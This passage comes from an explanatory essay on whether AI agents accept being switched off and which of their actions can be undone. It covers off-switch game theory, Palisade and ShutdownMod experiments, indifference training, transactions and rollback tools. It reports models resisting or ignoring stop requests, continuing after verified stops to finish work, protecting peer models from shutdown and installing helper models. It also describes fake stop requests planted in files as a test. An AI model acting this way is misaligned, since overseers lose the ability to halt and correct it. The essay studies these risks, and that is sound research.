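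Designers could make the agent less confident than its evidence warrants, but this makes it less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. The model also assumes that the person's decision is the agent's only source of information about what she wants. If the agent has other sources, it may have reason to disable the switch, consult those sources, and then decide for itself.

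A larger assumption is that the agent's goal is the person's good. The agent that maximises closures gets no useful information from the employee's objection, so it has no reason to defer in the game.

### What happens when the assumptions weaken

Neth identifies three conditions the proof needs. The agent must maximise expected utility (the average value of the outcomes to the person), be certain that it will update its beliefs correctly, and have perfect access to the person's preferences.

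He tests the last of these with an assistant, Rob, deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if Alice's answer always reflects what she wants. But Rob might mishear her, or she might be lying or deceiving herself. Once the chance of a misleading answer exceeds about 1.2%, Rob does better by booking without asking.

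At an error rate of 2%, Rob would still be happy to hear her answer because the information is free, but it would make the booking regardless of what she said. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues justify deference by analogy with a theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average. Neth's example shows that an agent can value what a person says and still ignore it.

Neth accepts that Rob is being reasonable if his initial beliefs are reasonable, since Alice probably does want the hotel. But the off-switch game was attractive because designers would not have to write down human preferences correctly. If deference depends on the agent's initial beliefs about those preferences, designers have to get those beliefs right instead, which is presumably no easier.

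His other doubts concern the agent's reasoning. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid information because it could be misleading. Updating beliefs exactly is also computationally intractable in general, and an agent that allows for its own updating errors can sometimes rationally refuse free information. I find these doubts less troubling than the hotel case because they apply only to agents that reason in particular ways, whereas any agent that deals with people has to allow for misleading answers. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) uses a different argument to reach a compatible result, that a robot certain about a person's preferences will disable its switch if she is only boundedly rational.

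In the original game, the person also knows everything the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its main example, an agent helps a person delete files. The person knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the agent knows whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely.

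| | Legacy code | Modern code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 7/4 if the agent runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. So the best policy bypasses the off-switch half the time, even though the person is perfectly rational and the agent wants exactly what she wants.

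One remedy is for the agent to tell her which code it has. If it can pass on everything it has observed, she can safely make every decision, and the average rises to 2. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving the person more information, or allowing only limited communication, can make the agent defer less often. They still assume a single round, a rational person, shared goals and free human attention, so relaxing one assumption was enough to lose the guarantee. A manager who sees only part of what an agent has seen is in the same position as the owner of the computer.

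*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, 2016) addresses a different problem, which arises while an agent is still learning. Suppose an agent can process old accounts, worth 10 a day, or new ones, worth 7. Staff interrupt it on half the days it spends on old accounts, and it earns nothing on those days. An agent that learns from what actually happened will value old accounts at 5 a day and switch to new ones, so it will have learned to avoid being interrupted.

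Some learning methods avoid this problem. Q-learning values a step by the best continuation available afterwards, even if an interruption forces the agent to do something else, so old accounts keep their value of 10. SARSA, a related method, learns from the continuation the agent actually followed, so it has to be modified to avoid the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues summarise the result as follows: such agents learn the best policy for their reward as if nobody had interfered, provided that interruptions are not too frequent. This keeps training from creating an aversion to the switch, but it does not cover an agent that understands what the switch does and plans around it.

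In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) define "shutdown instructability", a form of corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction. A corrigible agent follows its overseer's instructions and does not inappropriately influence the overseer. Carey and Everitt prove that if an agent has shutdown instructability, it shuts down when appropriate, people keep their autonomy, and the user comes to no harm. The ban on influence matters because an agent could otherwise obey every stop order and still escape control by talking the overseer out of giving one. The protection also depends on someone knowing when to give the instructions. The proof applies only to agents that have the property, so developers still have to find out whether theirs does.

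### What models do when asked to stop

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research tested whether AI models would let themselves be shut down in *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2025). Thorstad describes the set-up in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). Thirteen leading models had to solve a list of maths problems, using a command to request each new problem. Partway through, each model received a message that its next request would trigger a shutdown script. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

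Three models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Their instructions had not told them to accept it, so these rates mostly reflect the priority the models gave to the task. The runs in which the instructions told them to comply are more informative. Resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers clarified that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. Its resistance fell to 2% only after they added that the shutdown instruction "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

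Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* traces the resistance of Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same environment to a misguided attempt to finish what the model took to be its main goal. When the prompt made clear that shutdown had priority, the resistance disappeared. Thorstad adds that it also disappeared in three leading models when the researchers explained how to comply, and when they told the models that a more capable system would replace them. If the models had been trying to preserve themselves, telling them about a replacement should have increased their resistance.

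This is good evidence against a survival instinct but weaker evidence against the coffee argument. In that argument too, an agent resists shutdown to finish its task, not because it has a survival instinct.

In *ShutdownMod* (October 2026), Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues ran a different test on a wider range of tasks. They took recordings of agents working on programming tasks, cut each one off, inserted a request to stop, and recorded how a model continued. They used 50 tasks from each of three collections, six versions of the request and ten cut-off points per recording, for a total of 63,000 tests across seven models. Two of the collections, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, are standard benchmarks, and the third, SWE-chat, contains real conversations between developers and coding agents.

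An agent that ignores a stop request may be resisting shutdown, or it may suspect that the request is fake. Biyani and colleagues therefore let the models check a cryptographic signature showing whether the request came from the trusted operator. With that check available, models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. The researchers also ran the benchmark tasks without any way to verify the request and, in another test, hid fake stop requests in files and query results that the agent had to read. The results for Terminal-Bench were as follows.

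| Model | Did not stop, signature check available | Did not stop, no check | Stopped for a fake request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

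Gemini almost always stops when its operator asks, but it also obeys most fake stop requests that outsiders plant in a file. A company that trains its agent to obey any stop request also lets outsiders switch it off. Fable 5 ignores nearly all the fake requests, but when it has no signature to check, it also ignores almost a quarter of the genuine ones. Signatures are a plausible solution, but the runs without them also lacked a reminder in the request, so the signature check may not account for the whole difference.

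Some agents carried on after confirming the signature. These cases made up 61% of the failures to stop on SWE-chat, 25% on SWE-bench and 11% on Terminal-Bench. The stated reasons seem to be more about finishing work than resisting control. Some responses gave the reason that the work was nearly finished and ready to submit. After a warning that it had used 95% of its budget and must stop, Kimi wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". On SWE-bench, about half of the responses that failed to stop contained no justification. Biyani and colleagues do not treat the stated reasons as proof of what caused the behaviour.

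Compliance also depended on the wording and timing of the request. On SWE-chat, Qwen failed to comply with 18.2% of plain requests to stop, compared with 6.1% of all requests. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek's failure rate rose from 1.6% early in the recordings to 6.1% near the end. A developer who tests only one phrasing at one moment could easily conclude that a model always complies.

In these tests the model had to agree to stop, but an employee can end an agent's process without its agreement. On the two benchmarks, nobody executed the commands the models wrote to try to carry on. The rates therefore measure how often a request to stop fails, which is a milder problem than an agent that defeats the off-switch. Requests matter most when ending one process isn't enough, for instance when the agent has started helpers that only it can find quickly.

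### From a maths test to a catastrophe

Thorstad disputes the claim that it is hard to build a competent agent that would shut down on request when it was about to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Arguments for existential risk need something like this claim, because otherwise people could switch the dangerous agent off. He does not deny the weaker claim that some models resist shutdown in some situations.

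He gives four reasons why the Palisade experiment does not support it. The models would have done no harm by continuing to solve maths problems. The experiment was a single study of one task. Once the instructions mentioned shutdown, most of the resistance to shutdown came from one of the thirteen models. Clearer instructions then removed most of the remaining resistance.

Biyani and colleagues have since weakened the objection about a single task. They found failures to stop in three settings, and no model complied in every scenario. But the failure rates were low, especially in models from the largest American developers, and again only a few lines of code were at stake. Their results leave Thorstad's argument about the step to catastrophe largely unchanged.

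A better reply is that researchers could keep clarifying their instructions until the model complied because they knew what had gone wrong. Someone stopping an agent in an emergency gets one attempt, may not know which instruction the model will rank higher, and may have only a vague suspicion to give as a reason. Thorstad himself recommends making shutdown requests clear and explaining them, especially where a catastrophe is possible.

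Thorstad's objection to the theory is that the agents in Thornley's theorems have not been asked to stop. A request gives an agent new information, and an agent that cares about human preferences should take a request to stop as a sign that something is badly wrong. He gives the example of his dog, which would like to eat what it has found on the pavement but drops it when told to.

Whether the agent stops can depend on how confident it was beforehand. In the off-switch game, suppose the employee errs 5% of the time. If the agent was 80% sure that its action was good and he says no, its confidence should fall to about 17%, so it stops. If it was 99% sure, its confidence falls only to about 84%. Acting is still worth about 5, so it carries on. Thorstad would answer that people can also express how worried they are. If the employee convinces the agent that a mistake is worth −200 instead of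 −20, acting is worth about −24, and even the confident agent stops.

For that to work, the agent must believe the warning and care about the loss. Thorstad thinks that people who fear catastrophe need to argue that future agents would do neither. He objects similarly to Krakovna and Kramar, whose conclusion assumes that every goal consistent with the training is equally likely. He points out that a model that has learned not to steal one kind of pet will probably not steal another kind it has never seen. He is right that trained models generalise better than this assumption allows, and the theorem is little help in estimating how likely agents are to resist being switched off in practice.

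An argument that AI will probably cause a catastrophe needs the premises that Thorstad finds missing. But anyone who offers an off-switch as a guarantee needs positive evidence that the agent will accept being switched off, and a lack of evidence that it would resist is not enough.

### Training agents to be indifferent

Developers could also try to design the agent's goal so that it won't resist being switched off. One old proposal adds a correction to the goal so that shutting down is always worth exactly as much to the agent as continuing. If finishing the job is worth 100, then so is being switched off halfway. The agent then has no reason to fight the switch, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working. Another proposal makes shutdown the goal and has the agent do useful work to earn it. The risk is that the agent finds a way to shut down without doing the work. *Quantifying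 stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an earlier design whose agent shuts down immediately if it can.

Thornley proposes training agents that have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent tries to do as well as possible whether the run is short or long, but it does not prefer either length, so in practice it picks the length at random. Thornley, Roman and colleagues first trained simple agents this way in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), using a gridworld, a small board on which an agent moves between squares and collects coins.

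Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to neural networks and language models. In one of their gridworlds, the agent can reach a coin worth 2 before it is shut down. If it first steps on a button that delays shutdown, it can reach a coin worth 4. An ordinary agent learns to press the button. Cullen and colleagues instead have each agent play the same board many times, with no memory of earlier rounds, and pay it

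reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here c is the value of the coin, m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of the length it chose, and i is the number of the round. There are k possible lengths, a is the number of times the agent has already chosen this one, and λ is a number below 1, set to 0.9 in the experiments. Dividing by m makes the coin worth 4 in a long run count the same as the coin worth 2 in a short one. The other factor discourages repetition. If the agent chose the long run in round 1, choosing it again in round 2 multiplies the reward by 0.9^0.5, or about 0.95, while choosing the short run multiplies it by about 1.05. Since the agent can't remember its earlier choices, it can't alternate between lengths, and its best policy is to press the button half the time.

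On boards not used in training, these agents collected a larger share of the coins available for their chosen length than ordinary agents did, by 11% or 18% depending on the training algorithm. Cullen and colleagues suspect the randomness keeps the agents from memorising the training boards.

*Towards shutdownable agents*, a later version of the work, tests the more important question of whether such an agent would go out of its way to avoid shutdown. The researchers trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on multiple-choice tasks, then offered them a new kind of choice in which a model could make an early shutdown less likely only by accepting a lower score for a run of any given length. With training, Qwen's average probability of taking the offer fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. Taking the offer was the most likely answer on more than half of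 the prompts before training, and on 1% or fewer afterwards. In an earlier experiment with a smaller Llama model, where the offer involved influencing a human overseer, the rate fell from 91% to 47%.

Those are large reductions, but a model that still tries to influence its overseer 47% of the time is unreliable. Llama also overgeneralized from its training and became reluctant to affect its shutdown time even when doing so would have improved its score in runs of every length. These were small models answering written questions, so nobody yet knows how the method would work on a large agent with real tools.

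Thorstad objects that the method imposes a "safety tax", a loss of performance in exchange for safety. In the example, the indifferent agent collects coins worth 3 on average, while an ordinary one collects coins worth 4. If the distant coin were worth 100, the averages would be 51 and 100. Cullen and colleagues concede that the total number of coins would be closer to what people mean by usefulness, but reply that an agent trained to maximise it would prefer longer runs and so might resist shutdown. The loss looks small for the wholesaler, where the employee decides how long the agent runs. It could be much larger for a machine that must keep itself running, such as an unmanned ship that has to decide when to refuel.

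An agent that is indifferent to its own shutdown might still act to protect or create other agents. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* collects findings in which models protected other models from shutdown, often without any explicit incentive. An indifferent agent might also start helpers if they improved its results in runs of every length. *Towards shutdownable agents* concedes that its method gives no guarantee against this, but argues that exact copies of the agent would be indifferent too, that building helpers with different preferences would probably require a separate training process, and that the agent would not give anything up to hide them. But an agent does not have to train a helper if it can download an existing model, and Claude installed one, Qwen, in Palisade's copying tests.

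## Which of an agent's actions can be undone?

Switching an agent off, with or without its cooperation, does not undo what it has already done. The employee at the wholesaler still has 400 wrongly closed accounts and 150 emails to deal with. Whether he can reverse an effect depends on whether it is in the agent's own working text, in a database the company controls, or with somebody else.

### The agent's state and the state of the world

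*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) distinguishes the agent's own state from the state of the world. The agent's own state is the text it is working from, including its conclusions so far. The state of the world covers whatever the agent's actions have changed outside that text. People can almost always return the agent's own state to an earlier point by cutting off the text after that point. The exceptions come from the leftover numbers that Shah and Kathrotia describe on some servers. People can restore the world only in part, and how much depends on the agent's actions.

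Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes. Idempotent actions, such as reading a file, change nothing. (Programmers normally use the word more broadly, for any action that has no further effect when repeated.) Reversible actions, such as creating a file, can be undone exactly, in this case by deleting the file. Compensable actions can't be undone exactly, but a further action, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee, can make the result acceptable. Irreversible actions, such as a settled payment, can't be undone, and there is no practical way to compensate for them.

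They then give each task a reversibility ratio:

ρ = (available tools that are idempotent or reversible) ÷ (all available tools)

A cut-down version of the travel task might give the agent six tools, for searching flights, checking visa rules, drafting an itinerary, booking a flight, emailing the itinerary and paying. The share of tools that are idempotent or reversible, ρ, is 3/6 = 0.5, because only the first three qualify.

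The ratio depends on which tools an agent has, not on how often it uses them. The wholesaler's agent has one tool each for reading contracts, editing accounts and sending email, so its ratio is 2/3 whether it sends one email or 150. Zhai and colleagues infer that at least a share 1 − ρ of an agent's steps will carry unavoidable costs, but that follows only if the agent uses its costly tools at least as often, on average, as its other tools.

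Their main result concerns a user who changes the instructions halfway through a task. If a compensable step conflicts with the new instructions, putting it right always involves some loss. If an irreversible step conflicts with them, no plan can fully satisfy the user. Both claims follow from the definitions of the classes, so they are only as reliable as the labels on the actions. They imply that a more capable model could not solve the problem, since it couldn't unsend an email either. Only different tools, such as a booking system with a cancel function, or a different order of steps can reduce these losses.

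Zhai and colleagues also prove that the agent should roll back to just before the first costly step that conflicts with the new instructions. This is the least costly choice among plans that keep every step up to some point and reverse everything after it. It can still be wasteful, because if the flight is wrong but the hotel the agent booked afterwards is fine, the rule cancels both.

### What a database can take back

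Database engineers ran into the same boundary long before anyone built AI agents. A transaction is a group of steps that either all take effect or none do. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) describes one way to achieve this, in which the database logs the old and new values of every record a transaction changes. If something goes wrong before the transaction commits (becomes final), the database works back through the log and restores the old values.

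If the wholesaler's agent had closed the 400 accounts in a single transaction, the employee could have aborted it and restored every account to its previous state. Nobody else would have seen a closed account in the meantime, because the database hides a transaction's changes from other users until it commits.

After that, only another transaction can change the result. If the company has underpaid someone, it makes a further payment. Gray compares this to an old bookkeeping rule that clerks correct mistakes by adding an entry, never by altering the books. He also sets apart "real" actions, which nobody can undo, such as dispensing cash or moving an aircraft's wing flaps. He illustrates this with the ball of string that Theseus unrolled in the Labyrinth. The string worked as a log that Theseus could follow back to the entrance, but following it could not revive the Minotaur he had killed.

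Restoring an old value can do damage even inside a database, if somebody has changed the record since. Suppose the wholesaler has 100 crates in stock and the agent mistakenly removes 10 from the count. A colleague then sells 5, leaving 85 on record. Restoring the old value of 100 erases the colleague's sale, whereas adding 10 gives the correct 95. Gray recommends logging the change instead of the old and new values wherever the changes are only additions and subtractions, and remarks that no one knows how widely this method can be applied. It does not work for an account's status. If a colleague has since closed one of the 400 accounts for a good reason, restoring last night's status reopens it.

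Programs that exchange messages are harder to roll back. In *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues describe how such programs recover from crashes by saving checkpoints and restarting from one of them. If program A goes back to a point before it sent a message, program B must go back to a point before it received that message, or B will hold a message that A has not sent. B's rollback can force a third program back, and in the worst case this cascade, which Elnozahy and colleagues call the domino effect, returns every program to its starting point.

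However many programs have to roll back, the system ends up consistent, because every program in it can do so. But a printer cannot undo a printed character, and a cash machine cannot take back the money it has paid out. So before the system sends any output to the outside world, it has to make sure it can recover the state that produced that output, whatever fails later. Engineers call this the output commit problem.

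An agent that returns to a checkpoint can also run into the output commit problem. Suppose the harness restores the agent to a point before it emailed customer 1182. The agent's working text no longer mentions the email, so the agent may send it again. Solving the output commit problem prevents this, because a record of the email survives the rollback. But the solution protects only against forgetting what the system has sent, so it wouldn't stop the agent from sending a notice based on a misread date.

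### A travel booking that fails at the third step

Transactions suit work that takes a second or two. Gray thought the idea "crumbles" when a travel agent has to deal with airlines, hotels and car rental companies, because each company completes its own transaction and the travel agent cannot abort it afterwards. Keeping one large transaction open for days would also lock records that other people need. Gray reports that deadlocks, in which two transactions wait for each other forever, appear to rise with the fourth power of a transaction's size, so doubling the size would produce 16 times as many.

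*SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed breaking a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a saga. Each step has a compensating step, and the database guarantees that either the whole saga completes or compensating steps make up for any part that was completed.

Suppose an AI agent books a trip this way.

1. It books a flight for £400 and notes how to cancel it.
2. It books a hotel for £300 and notes how to cancel that.
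3. It tries to rent a car, but there are none left, and the traveller can't do without one.
4. It cancels the hotel, which is free.
5. It cancels the flight, and the airline keeps £60.

The traveller has lost £60. Other people may also have lost something, because each booking was visible to them as soon as it went through. Someone who found the flight full between steps 1 and 5 may have bought a more expensive ticket, and the cancellation doesn't refund the extra money she spent.

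Compensation can fail. If the hotel's cancellation page is down, the agent has to keep trying or pass the problem to a person. Gray suggested that when everything else fails, the compensating step might message a person for help.

Booking in a different order would have made the trip cheaper to abandon. If cars are unavailable 10% of the time and the other bookings always succeed, booking the flight first costs an average of £6 per trip in cancellation fees, while trying the car first costs nothing. Agents should therefore start with the steps most likely to fail and leave the hardest to reverse until last, although these two rules conflict when a non-refundable ticket is also the booking most likely to sell out.

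Researchers later worked out what counts as a correct compensation. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* describes a range from ordinary undo to steps that programmers design for one application. In The Register's *Deconstructing databases with Jim Gray* (2006), Gray judged that more than 25 years of work on nesting transactions had brought little success. He thought the accountants had been right from the start, and that the best anyone can do is run a new transaction that reverses the old one as far as possible.

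*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applies this to AI agents by looking for the compensating steps before the agent acts. The software scores each step from 0 to 1. An exact inverse scores highest, a compensation with some loss scores lower, and an external side effect scores 0. A sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and the software blocks any call that scores below 0.80. One irreversible step is therefore enough to block a sequence, but the number of steps makes no difference, so ten steps that each score 0.9 also score 0.9 together. If these scores were independent chances of recovery, all ten steps could be undone only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349). Kang and colleagues do not present the scores as probabilities. They come from weights that a person assigned to each tool in advance.

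### Three requirements for exact restoration

*Can You Undo It?* sets three requirements for restoring the exact earlier state after an action:

1. Somebody has recorded the earlier state in full.
2. The person or program in charge can write it back without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A log of the agent's actions may meet only the first requirement. The wholesaler meets the first two for its closed accounts, because it has a nightly copy of the database and permission to load it. It meets the third only until customers notice. If each customer has a 5% chance per hour of trying to log in, about 20 of the 400 will have found their accounts closed after one hour and about 135 after eight. The employee can reopen all 400 accounts at either time, but after eight hours he will also have to apologise to about 135 customers.

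The requirements underlie five classes. The examples below are tools from the registry that accompanies the paper.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Reading from a database | Act |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the exact earlier state | Saving a version of some files in Git, a version-control program | Act, then notify |
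| R2, compensable | A known further action at a limited, knowable cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or spend from an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing is sufficient | Running a command that changes database records | Never act alone |

Creating a table counts as only compensable, because deleting it can leave a small internal table behind. The R4 label for a database edit assumes that the company has made no special arrangements. A company can lower the class to R1 by saving the old values first, provided the software confirms the save before the edit goes ahead. Saving data first can't lower the class of a disclosure. Tools that the software doesn't recognise also count as R4.

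The two classifications disagree about email. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction. *Can You Undo It?* puts any intended delivery to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the message. A correction is enough if the agent gave the wrong time for a meeting, but not if it told one customer about another customer's discount. Any single label for the email tool will therefore be wrong in one of these cases, and R4 is the more cautious choice.

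The registry covers 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to outside software. It places 62.1% of the tools in R0, 21.5% in R4, and the other 16.4% in the three classes in between. Of the 203 tools that change anything, 115 are in R4. The authors drafted these labels with AI assistance, and the labels describe the available tools, not what agents do with them.

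One of the two authors also reviewed 150 of the labels, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Of his 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and 6 were lower. The sample deliberately included every R1 and R2 tool, so 75 out of 148 understates the agreement across the registry. Weighting each class by its actual size gives about 74%.

The agreement is almost entirely at the two ends of the scale. The reviewer confirmed 28 of the 34 tools in R0 (harmless) and 30 of the 34 in R4 (can't be undone), but only 1 of the 31 in R1 (true undo), moving the other 30 to a higher class. *Can You Undo It?* attributes the differences partly to assumptions about whether outsiders would observe the change and who could perform the recovery. A review by one author with AI suggestions can't settle which classifications are right, but it does show how much the answer depends on facts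 that a tool's description leaves out.

### Effects that end up with other people

Restoring an earlier state requires write access to whatever the agent changed. A company has that access to its own database, but not to its customers' memories, a supplier's bank account or a sheet of metal.

Disclosure is the clearest case of an action that can't be undone. The wholesaler can delete an email from its own server, and perhaps even from the recipient's inbox, but the recipient may already have read or forwarded it. Restoring a backup doesn't help, because the problem is that someone else now has the company's data.

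Payments are hard to undo because recipients rely on them. Suppose the agent pays £10,000 to the wrong supplier, who uses the money for wages. If the bank takes the money back, the supplier must either recover the wages from its staff or bear the loss. The staff have already spent their pay, so they can't return to an earlier state as the programs in the domino effect can. In an interview with Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, Gray gave the example of handing somebody a dollar bill. He could ask for it back, but that would be a new action, and the other person might refuse.

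Gray's other examples in that interview were drilling a hole in a piece of metal and firing a missile. These actions usually don't meet the second requirement. A factory may have a complete record of a part in the form of a perfect drawing made before the agent drilled it, but it can't use the drawing to restore the metal. The factory can compensate by making a new part, at additional cost.

Changes in what people believe are the easiest effects to overlook because no system records them. A customer who reads that her account has closed may sign with a competitor before the wholesaler apologizes the next day, and she will still know that it makes this kind of mistake. Inside the company, a manager who reads in the agent's report that 400 customers have left may order less stock for next month. Correcting the database does not correct that order, and everyone may have forgotten that it was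 based on the wrong figure.

### Holding an action before its release

An email that is still in the company's outgoing queue meets all three requirements. The company has a full record of it and can delete it without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen it. The email therefore stays reversible for as long as the company holds it. Gray made this a rule for real actions in databases. The system first logs them, and carries them out only when the transaction commits. It numbers each action so that a restart does not repeat it. The monitors that Ligatti and colleagues analysed use the same method to enforce rules.

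The company pays for this in delay. Suppose 5% of the agent's emails are wrong, each wrong email costs £40, and each minute of delay costs a penny per email. Someone is checking the queue, and the chance that a mistake is still unnoticed after h minutes is e^(−h/30). The expected cost per email in pounds is then

0.05 × 40 × e^(−h/30) + 0.01h

| Hold | Cost of mistakes | Cost of delay | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
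| None | £2.00 | £0.00 | £2.00 |
| 10 minutes | £1.43 | £0.10 | £1.53 |
| 57 minutes | £0.30 | £0.57 | £0.87 |
| 2 hours | £0.04 | £1.20 | £1.24 |
| 24 hours | £0.00 | £14.40 | £14.40 |

With these invented figures, the best hold is about 57 minutes, which cuts the total cost by more than half, but only because someone is checking the queue. If nobody is, the same hold costs £2.57 per email, which is more than sending every email immediately.

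Holding is also a poor fit for work that depends on replies, such as negotiating with a supplier or booking a trip. If the company holds each of the three travel bookings for 57 minutes, the trip takes nearly three hours to arrange, and someone else may take the last seat. The agent has to either act immediately and rely on compensation, or ask a person first.

Asking a person for approval takes their attention as well as time. *Can You Undo It?* estimates how much by replaying recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, and counting the calls at which a policy of asking before every action in R2 or above would have paused. The main version of the policy, which also treats sending data out as irreversible once the agent has read something, would have paused 1,904 times in 1,209 harmless runs, or about 1.6 times per run. Of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent had succeeded,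 only 119 would have finished without a pause. When a task takes an agent two minutes, one or two questions may account for most of the waiting time.

### Training agents to avoid irreversible steps

A company can also try to build an agent that avoids irreversible steps by itself. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed a penalty for what they call relative reachability, which *Can You Undo It?* cites as a forerunner. The penalty grows with the number of situations that the agent could have reached if it had done nothing, but can no longer reach after acting. In simplified form,

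score = reward − β × (share of situations lost)

where β sets how much the designers care about keeping options open. Suppose a robot earns 10 for taking a short route that breaks a vase and 9 for walking around it. With the vase broken, half of all the situations it could have reached, namely those with an intact vase, are gone. The short route then scores 10 − 0.5β, so the robot walks around the vase if β is greater than 2.

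The penalty compares the present with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. If it compared the present with the starting situation instead, the agent would also lose points for irreversible changes that other people made, and would have a reason to prevent them. The wholesaler's agent, for example, would have a reason to stop customers from leaving, which the wholesaler does not want.

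Other methods learn from experience which actions can be undone. Kang and colleagues mention agents that learn how well they can return to where they started, and others that learn to estimate which of two situations comes first. If whole vases always come before broken ones, breaking a vase is probably irreversible. An agent can learn this without anyone labelling its actions, but it needs to have seen many examples of irreversible damage, and a company would rather not produce those with real customers.

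All these methods cover only situations that the agent can represent. A vase in a simulated room is easy to represent, but a customer's opinion of the wholesaler is not. The penalty also applies to irreversible steps that are part of the job, such as emailing notices to customers whose contracts really have ended. If the designers set β high enough to deter every email that might be a mistake, the agent will stop sending the correct ones too.

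## How well does undo work for AI agents in practice?

Several research groups have built undo into the software that runs AI agents and measured how much it helps. Most measured whether agents finish more tasks, which is easier to test than whether undo limits the damage from mistakes. Some systems save copies while the agent works, and others list its actions in order to reverse them later. A third kind checks whether an action can be reversed before allowing it.

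### Returning to a checkpoint

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a command for rewinding their own work. Before each decision the model makes, the software saves a checkpoint of the text the model is working from and the files in the agent's working folder. An agent that gets stuck can ask to rewind. It then sees a list of its checkpoints, with a summary of what it did after each. It picks one and writes a note about what went wrong. The software restores the files, cuts the text back to the same point, adds the note, and lets the agent carry on.

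The main test used 82 long engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements that the final result had to meet together. After each submission, the agent learned only the first requirement it had failed, and the run ended when it failed the same requirement five times in a row. GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of the tasks when it could only continue from its current state, and 87.8% when it could rewind. Zhuang and colleagues designed these tasks so that later steps depend on earlier ones, which probably favours rewinding. On Terminal-Bench 2, which they did not design, rewinding raised success only from 78.7% to 83.1%.

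They also removed one part of the method at a time.

| What happens when the agent is stuck | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- |
| Files and text go back, and the agent keeps a note | 87.8% |
| Files go back, text does not | 65.9% |
| Nothing goes back | 62.2% |
| Files and text go back, but there is no note | 51.2% |
| Text goes back, files do not | 43.9% |

The agents in the last two rows did worse than agents with no undo. Without a note about the failed attempt, an agent can easily repeat it. If undo restores the agent's earlier text but not its files, the agent works from outdated information about those files. An employee at the wholesaler would create the same mismatch by restarting the agent from a saved session while the 400 accounts were still closed.

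How well undo works also depends on which checkpoint the agent returns to. In one task, an agent had repaired a software library and then ran a script with the wrong setting, which overwrote six test files it was supposed to preserve. Continuing from there, an agent could only make imitations of the lost files. Starting over restored the originals but lost the repair, and none of the 26 restarts met every requirement. Rewinding to just before the script ran preserved both the original files and the repair.

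The note can mislead the agent. If the agent writes "The import script is fixed" and the software then restores the old script, the note is no longer true. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ROLLBACK THE WORLD, KEEP THE REFLECTION*, therefore exclude claims about the current state from what the agent keeps. The agent keeps the goal, what it has learned about how its surroundings behave, a history of its attempts and the reasons for the last failure. A separate reviewer also checks the run at intervals, in case the agent hasn't noticed that it is stuck. Their method raised the average success rate by up to 6.57 percentage points.

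None of this would help the wholesaler much. Zhuang and colleagues' software restores only the working folder. It can't undo network requests, calls to outside services or changes to running programs, so it couldn't restore the customer database or unsend the emails. Their agents also rewound after an automatic checker had detected an error, but the wholesaler's agent gets no signal that it has misread a date. Even with the checker, an agent that could rewind rescued only 30% of 50 runs that had already failed, compared with 8% for an agent that simply continued.

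### Reversing the actions one by one

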